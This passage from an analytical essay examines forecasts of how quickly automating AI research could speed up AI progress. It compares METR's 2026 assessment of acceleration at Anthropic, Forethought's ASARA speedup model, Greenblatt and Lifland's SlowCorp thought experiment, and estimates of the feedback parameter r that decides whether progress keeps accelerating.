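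The AI Futures Project used a survey of 12 people to compare the gain in taste per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top with the gain between the median and the top. The median ratio was 1.01 if the answers referred to 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if they referred to 100. A ratio of 1 fits the model's assumption that the gain per standard deviation is constant. The survey supports this assumption only weakly, because the 12 people were estimating something that none of them had measured.

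Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) combined studies of how much individual workers produce in other occupations. In the most complex jobs, one standard deviation of output was 48% of the average, compared with 19% in the simplest. A worker one standard deviation above average in one of these complex jobs therefore produces about 1.5 times as much as the average worker, close to the 1.53 that the AI Futures Model uses for taste.

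The agreement is weaker for top researchers. At 3.1 standard deviations above the average, adding 48% for each standard deviation gives 2.5 times the average output, and compounding it gives 3.4 times. The model's original figure for taste was 3.7. Output data from ordinary jobs can't show which pattern holds for exceptional AI researchers, let alone what happens beyond the human range.

Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) studied the team sizes of 398 British life-science group leaders. Adding a member to a group increased its publications by about a fifth as much as funding another group leader would. If a leader counts as five members, a leader with ten members produces 1.5 times as much as a leader with five, using 1.8 times as many people. That implies that output grows with headcount raised to an exponent of about 0.67, close to the λ of 0.7 that Davidson and Greenblatt have used.

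However, citations and journal prestige rose only very weakly with group size, so the exponent for valuable research could be much lower. Better leaders may also attract larger groups, which would make extra members look more useful than they are. Studies of people, like the agent experiments, find that close communication spreads good solutions quickly but can end the search too early. Wang and colleagues cite research in which dividing an organisation into separate groups preserved its variety of ideas.

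### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines a whole company. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this estimate refers to well-specified tasks, most of which have clear answers. The agent experiments have the same limitation.

The public part of METR's estimate rests on an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other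 developers' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

All these figures measure how fast the models improve, and many combinations of headcount, speed and quality could have the same effect. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much labour would have to grow to double overall progress. Because progress also comes from growing training compute, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raised the estimate to perhaps ten times because new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic staff informally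 reported a gain of about 12 times.

Cotra equates the tenfold gain with every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and stresses that this differs from having ten times as many people. In the formula for research labour, ten times the speed is equivalent to 27 times the headcount at λ = 0.7, 100 times at λ = 0.5 and about 320 times at λ = 0.4. A model that made each researcher's work ten times as productive, with no extra copies, would have the same effect as the tenfold speedup. METR's result is consistent with any of these possibilities.

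Figures from OpenAI suggest that headcount alone is unlikely to explain the tenfold gain. OpenAI reported 3.1 days of agent work per day of human work for August. If each agent counts as a person, its research workforce is 4.1 times as large as it would be without agents, which is equivalent to 2.7 times the labour at λ = 0.7 and 2.0 times at λ = 0.5. If Anthropic used agents to a similar extent, speed, quality or a better division of work would have to account for the remaining factor of about four or five. But Anthropic may run many more agents than OpenAI did, and the tenfold gain is uncertain.

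Extra experiments could also explain part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive would also give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In that model, doubling the pace of software progress takes 3.5 times the labour if experiment compute stays on its old trend, but only twice the labour if compute also doubles. Tadepalli estimates that AI then accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's guess of about 80%.

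The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread still in use in late 2026. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models but coding agents were still weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. That later acceleration could therefore be the same one-time gain from training models to reason. If so, it would be weak evidence about automated researchers of any kind.

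Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI has greatly increased research labour, which he measures in "quality-adjusted" terms that combine the number of AI copies with their ability. He concludes that progress has roughly doubled without running into a shortage of experiments, which rules out the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra compute.

How far that conclusion applies depends on how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from extra coding labour and how much from better-chosen experiments, and that split is missing. The AI Futures Model's range for the speedup from unlimited coding labour starts at a factor of two. If extra coding labour produced most of the acceleration, Anthropic would already be close to a twofold speedup from coding labour alone, and the lowest values in the range would look too pessimistic. If better-chosen experiments produced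 most of it, the maximum speedup from coding labour could still be as low as two.

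## How far projected speedups depend on the exchange rate

Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast while people still did much of the research. Forecasts of full automation assume a far larger increase in labour, such as 900-fold under ASARA.

### The immediate gain from ASARA

Forethought's formula converts 30 times the headcount and 30 times the speed into a 15-fold speedup. The formula discounts extra copies more than extra speed, so the same amount of thinking can produce very different results depending on how it is divided between copies and speed.

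The table gives new calculations of the speedup for three ways of reaching a 900-fold increase, with labour's weight relative to experiments kept at 0.5.

| Replacement for each human researcher | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 copies at human speed | 3.9 times | 7.7 times | 10.8 times |
| 30 copies at 30 times human speed | 10.8 times | 15 times | 18 times |
| One copy at 900 times human speed | 30 times | 30 times | 30 times |

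The weight on labour matters more than λ for the middle row. Cutting the weight from 0.5 to 0.25 replaces every figure with its square root, so 15 becomes 3.9 and 30 becomes 5.5.

The exchange rate x does not affect this speedup, because ASARA's copies are only as good as the people they replace. If all the copies matched top researchers instead, the 2.5-fold gain from the *AI 2027* survey would raise the speedup to 38. To get the same result without better copies, the company would need 21 times as many of them.

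Davidson and Houlden compared the formula with several other estimates:

| Method | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Asking AI researchers for the total gain from abundant labour | 10 times |
| Asking them about each source of gain separately | 28 times |
| Asking how much less compute per person would slow them down | 21 times |
| The formula | 15 times |
| *AI 2027*'s analysis, for a superhuman coder | 5 times |
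| *AI 2027*'s analysis, for a superhuman AI researcher | 417 times |

The median is 8, in a range of 2 to 32. It is lower than most of the estimates because weaker AI systems will probably have made the easiest improvements before ASARA arrives.

The two *AI 2027* figures differ by a factor of 83. In capability, ASARA falls between a superhuman coder, which leaves other parts of research to people, and a superhuman AI researcher. *AI 2027* has roughly 200,000 superhuman AI researchers running at 50 times human speed. By Forethought's formula, that workforce would make progress only 2.3 times as fast as ASARA at a company with 1,000 researchers, where 30,000 copies run at 30 times human speed. Higher quality would have to supply another factor of 12 to raise the speedup from 15 to 417. That is about twice the survey's 6.25-fold gain from replacing an all-median staff with top researchers.

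### Five researchers' estimates

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024, the interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had a workforce like ASARA's. In this scenario, the company's compute for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the AI workforce would run on additional chips.

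| Researcher | Speedup of one past project | Speedup of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times for three years' worth of progress, 2 to 2.5 for ten, 3 for thirty |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly much more | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times for three years' worth, 2.5 to 3.3 for ten |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 times for three years' worth, 5 to 10 for ten |

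The researchers' median answer for the shortest period, counting each researcher once, is a 3.3-fold speedup. This covers all AI progress, including the part that comes from more chips, which automation would not speed up in this scenario. If chips and software each normally account for half of progress, software would have to improve 5.6 times as fast to produce that overall speedup, which is closer than 3.3 to Forethought's median of 8.

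Most of the five researchers said the main bottleneck was the time it takes to run experiments. Their estimates of the gain from better decisions varied widely. For better-designed experiments, the estimates ran from 10% to a factor of five. For better allocation of people and chips, Researcher 5 expected a gain of 5% and Researcher 3 a factor of 10 to 100. One researcher argued that many people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits further improvement. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so a company that ran more of those could gain a lot.

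The interviewers found the five researchers through their professional networks and considered them most representative of people who expect fairly rapid progress. The researchers also disagreed about whether a speedup would last. Researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow over longer periods, while Researcher 4 expected it to shrink from 10 to about 3.

### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask how much a company would lose if its researchers were fewer, slower and less able. The three companies they compare have the same total compute but different amounts of time to use it.

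| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | All at the median | An ordinary mix | All world-class |
| H100s available throughout | About 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 copies of an AI that matches the best human researcher and works 50 times as fast. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, automation should speed up algorithmic progress at least tenfold. Greenblatt's best guess is 20-fold.

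These answers imply a weight for labour. Suppose that better staff make AutomatedCorp 2.5 times as fast, as in the *AI 2027* survey, and that λ is 0.3 for a workforce growing from 4,000 to 200,000. With a labour weight of 0.5, AutomatedCorp would be 32 times as fast as NormalCorp. A 20-fold speedup implies a weight of 0.41, and a tenfold speedup implies 0.27. Greenblatt's guesses are therefore lower than the speedup Forethought's formula would give for the same workforce.

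The argument fails if cutting labour hurts much more than adding it helps, and Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons it might. Extra workers are worth less in a larger company, so they made AutomatedCorp's staff 50 times larger than NormalCorp's but SlowCorp's only five times smaller. With λ at 0.7 for the smaller change and 0.3 for the larger one, the two changes have effects of about the same size.

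A week may also be worth less than a fiftieth of a year because people need time to get started and to switch between tasks. Greenblatt suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks to account for this. Fifty uninterrupted years might likewise be worth more than 50 separate ones, but Greenblatt acknowledges that the shorter deadline probably does more harm.

The comparison is also uneven in researcher quality. SlowCorp loses its best people, while AutomatedCorp keeps its best and raises everyone else to their level. If a few excellent researchers produce most of the progress, SlowCorp's loss would be larger than AutomatedCorp's gain. Shifting every researcher up or down by the same amount would make the comparison fairer, but AutomatedCorp would then need researchers better than any human, which is harder to imagine.

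Another objection is that companies already balance spending on staff and chips, so speeding up researchers might help much less than slowing them down would hurt. Similarly, a farm that loses almost all its water grows far less wheat, but one with 100 times the water it needs grows little more. Greenblatt doubts that AI research is so finely balanced, because its available compute grew by more than seven orders of magnitude in the 12 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system. Companies also can't buy much faster employees at any price, so nothing suggests that human speed is ideal.

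The post also describes hypothetical aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and have only median researchers. They could make the same objections to becoming as fast and capable as humans, and they would be wrong if SlowCorp is so much worse off. Someone who thinks returns fall sharply just above the human level therefore needs evidence specific to that level.

A constant-elasticity formula predicts some asymmetry between cutting and adding labour, even though it doesn't treat the human level as special. With equal weights and the AI Futures Model's median ρ of −0.155, a hundredfold cut in discounted labour reduces the rate of experiments 15-fold, but a hundredfold increase raises it only 6.7-fold. An asymmetry of this size, about a factor of two, would lower Greenblatt's estimate but not overturn it.

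The same kind of formula sets a ceiling on the speedup. With ρ at −0.2, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The value of x affects how soon labour approaches that ceiling, but not the ceiling itself. *AI 2027*'s 417-fold speedup would be possible only if better researchers also learned more from each experiment.

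### From a speedup to an acceleration

After the initial jump, better software supplies more research labour, which produces still better software. Progress accelerates if r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles, is above 1. Davidson and Houlden reach their median of 1.2 in six steps:

| Step | Change | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Historical training efficiency in computer vision | | 1.4 |
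| Better training also produces smarter models | × 2 (the exchange rate x) | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run also count | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 3/4 | 3 |
| Researchers can't develop methods for ever-larger hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Some of the easier gains are used up before ASARA arrives | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates of how long the efficiency of image-recognition training took to double. Epoch AI estimated nine months, while an OpenAI method that holds ability fixed gave 16 months.

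For the last step, Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero over the ten or so OOMs of improvement that remain. They expect software to use up three of those OOMs by 2030, so r loses three-tenths of its value. That makes the whole chain proportional to x:

r = 0.6x

Progress therefore accelerates at the median only if x is above about 1.7. The table shows new calculations for four values of x. The chance that r exceeds 1 is calculated from Forethought's spread, which is uniform on a logarithmic scale from a third of the median to three times the median.

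| x | Median r | Chance that r is above 1 | Change in the time each software doubling takes, at first | AI progress in the first year, at recent rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.7 | 31% | 11% longer | 2 years |
| 1.7 | 1.0 | 51% | Almost none | 3 years |
| 2 | 1.2 | 58% | 3% shorter | 4 years |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 68% | 7% shorter | 6 years |

The last column uses Forethought's equations with an initial speedup of 8, an exponent on headcount of 0.3 and 11 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training efficiency left to gain. It converts those OOMs into equivalent copies at each value of x. Compute stays fixed, and software normally accounts for half of AI progress, so eight years' worth of software progress counts as four years of AI progress.

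At x = 2, the feedback loop adds almost nothing over the first year as a whole, because a steady eightfold speedup would also bring four years of progress in that time. The pace rises to about 25% above its starting value, then falls as software gets closer to its limits. The feedback matters much more at x = 2.5, where the same initial speedup brings six years of progress. At x = 1.1, the pace falls from the start.

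The initial speedup has a comparable effect. With x fixed at 2, a twofold speedup produces about one year of progress in the first year, and a 32-fold speedup produces about six. In the 32-fold case, progress slows sharply before the year ends because it is approaching the limits.

### The headline forecasts

Forethought's published probabilities come from simulations that randomly draw all of these parameters except x, which is fixed at 2. The simulations give about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year and about a 20% chance of at least ten years. The chances of the same progress within four months are about 40% and 10%.

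Including the time needed to retrain models changes these results by only one or two percentage points. In a version where AI's contribution grows gradually before full automation, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, partly because that version starts with a higher r and more room for improvement.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that *AI 2027*'s median scenario compresses six years of progress into eight months, and that their own model gives about a 20% chance of faster progress than that. They expect progress 30 times as fast as today's only if AI discovers a fundamentally different way of making progress.

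### What efficiency gains can do alone

Forethought tried to avoid estimating the uncertain value of a smarter model by counting only improvements that reduce the compute needed to run models. An appendix starts from the same r of 1.4 and lowers it to about 1, because a fourfold gain in training efficiency reduces the compute needed to run a model only two- to fourfold. Improvements after training, such as storing a model's numbers at lower precision, raise r to between 1 and 2. Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress could fairly easily accelerate even if models never became smarter.

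However, the appendix leaves out the last three steps of the main estimate, which account for fixed compute for experiments, fixed hardware and the loss of easier gains. These constraints would affect efficiency research too. Together they multiply r by 0.3, which leaves it between 0.3 and 0.6. With Forethought's usual spread, the chance that r is above 1 would then be at most about a quarter. Sustained acceleration therefore depends on models becoming better at research as well as needing less compute to run.

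*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the outcome of an efficiency-based model as a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. Ord regards such a model as a kind of lower bound, since a company could also use its researchers to make AI more intelligent. When the missing adjustments are added, the lower bound no longer shows acceleration.

Ord also argues that many models overstate how fast progress can become. In equations like Forethought's, any r above 1 would make software progress infinite in a finite time if software had no limits. That can't happen if each cycle of the feedback loop takes a fixed minimum time, however large each improvement is. A high x makes each generation of AI models better, but each generation still takes time to train and test.

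### Other starting points for r

The 1.4 at the start of the chain is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated it with only an average growth rate for computer vision, and measured research effort by the number of published authors. Epoch gives more weight to its estimate for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine with detailed records of each improvement. For Stockfish, r is about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Starting the chain from 0.83 gives a median r of 0.7 at x = 2, and x would have to reach 2.8 before progress accelerated.

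The adjustment for scarce experiments could be larger too. Forethought's formula gives labour half the weight, which would halve r if experiment compute had grown as fast as research labour. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter, partly because frontier-scale experiments have grown larger without becoming more numerous. Halving r instead would lower their median to 0.8. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, find that accounting for compute cuts the returns to research about threefold, to below 1. If Forethought's chain used a threefold cut, x would have to be about 3.8 to restore acceleration.

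Ho and Whitfill's estimates before that adjustment are higher. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The 90% intervals for two of the three include values below 1. They average the underlying parameters and calculate that progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half if no other bottleneck appeared.

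Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency is worth doubling the number of researchers, which makes x equal to 1. They call this assumption potentially questionable. Their average λ of 1.4 also looks too high. It implies that ten times as many researchers would make progress 25 times as fast, while every other forecast assumes diminishing returns to extra researchers. Lowering λ to 0.6 while keeping the same r makes the tenfold increase take about three years. Raising x to 2 as well shortens that to about ten months.

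Estimates by Cunningham and colleagues provide a separate check on x. They estimate that ten times the effective compute is worth 9 to 90 times as many copies, so one doubling of training efficiency is worth 1 to 2 doublings of headcount. Adding Forethought's half a doubling for lower running costs gives an x of about 1.5 to 2.5, which corresponds to a median r of 0.9 to 1.5. This range supports Forethought's choice of 2 for x, but r could still be above or below 1.

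Their conclusion depends on the speed of past progress. Their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is a 15% gain in research effort per capability point, which assumes that training efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They also cite an estimate that training efficiency improves tenfold a year. At that rate, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% gain they infer from surveys would exceed it.

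In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors say that the effect of better models on the pace of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain relationship in the framework.

### Models that do not convert quality into copies

The AI Futures Model has no x, but it depends just as heavily on the value of better models. Its projected time from full coding automation to superintelligence is very sensitive to how quickly AI research taste improves with effective compute. The table shows how the pace would change after software improved by six orders of magnitude if training compute and the rate of experiments stayed fixed. The calculations are new and use Lifland's median values for everything except the gain in taste.

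| Gain in research taste per OOM | Pace after six OOMs, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| 1.2 standard deviations (Greenblatt's estimate for general ability) | 0.3 times |
| 1.35 standard deviations (Lifland's launch setting) | 0.4 times |
| 2 standard deviations | 2 times |

Acceleration isn't necessary for a fast transition. Only 38% of the launch simulations accelerated through taste alone, but many of the others still reached superintelligence quickly. The median simulation took five years to get from full coding automation to superintelligence. Lifland expected two years and Kokotajlo a year and a half, because both thought the model left out some reasons for faster progress.

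METR's simpler model, from February 2026, leaves out research taste and full automation of AI research. If AI can do a fraction f of the tasks, people divide their labour among the rest, which multiplies effective labour by 1/(1 − f). The model assumes that automated tasks never delay the others, so its result is the same whether AI does them with many copies or a few fast ones.

The median date for 99% automation in METR's model is 2032. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher and AI software at least 1,000 times more efficient in most simulations. Automating 99% of tasks multiplies effective labour by 100, but that alone makes progress only about 1.6 to 5 times as fast because METR gives labour a low weight. Growth in computing power adds more to research output in the model than growth in labour does.

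The 2032 date is most sensitive to how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how quickly better software leads to more automation. The weight given to labour has little effect on the date but matters greatly in forecasts that hold compute fixed. The date now looks late. Before its measurements at Anthropic, METR assumed that AI was making research labour 1.3 to 2 times as productive in January 2026, and several forecasters now expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027.

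### Conclusions that hold at every setting

Full automation with many fast copies speeds up software research under every assumption considered here. Even if labour has a weight of only 0.12, the bottom of METR's range, and λ is 0.2, ASARA makes software progress about 1.6 times as fast. But a speedup that small would not make up for a halt in the growth of computing power. If chips and software normally contribute equally, software would then have to improve twice as fast to keep overall progress at its usual pace.

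No value of x between 1.1 and 2.5 produces ten years of progress in the first year when the other parameters stay at Forethought's medians. Even an initial speedup of 32 and an x of 2.5 give only about seven years, because software gets close to its limits. Forethought's median estimate of the room for improvement before those limits is 11 OOMs, or roughly 9 to 11 years of overall progress at recent rates, so compressing ten years into one would use up nearly all of it. Forecasts of progress this fast therefore depend mainly on how much software can improve.

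Estimates of x fall on both sides of 1.7, the value at which Forethought's median forecast switches from slowing down to speeding up. Forecasting continued acceleration on a fixed supply of chips therefore requires judging how much better each new model is at research.
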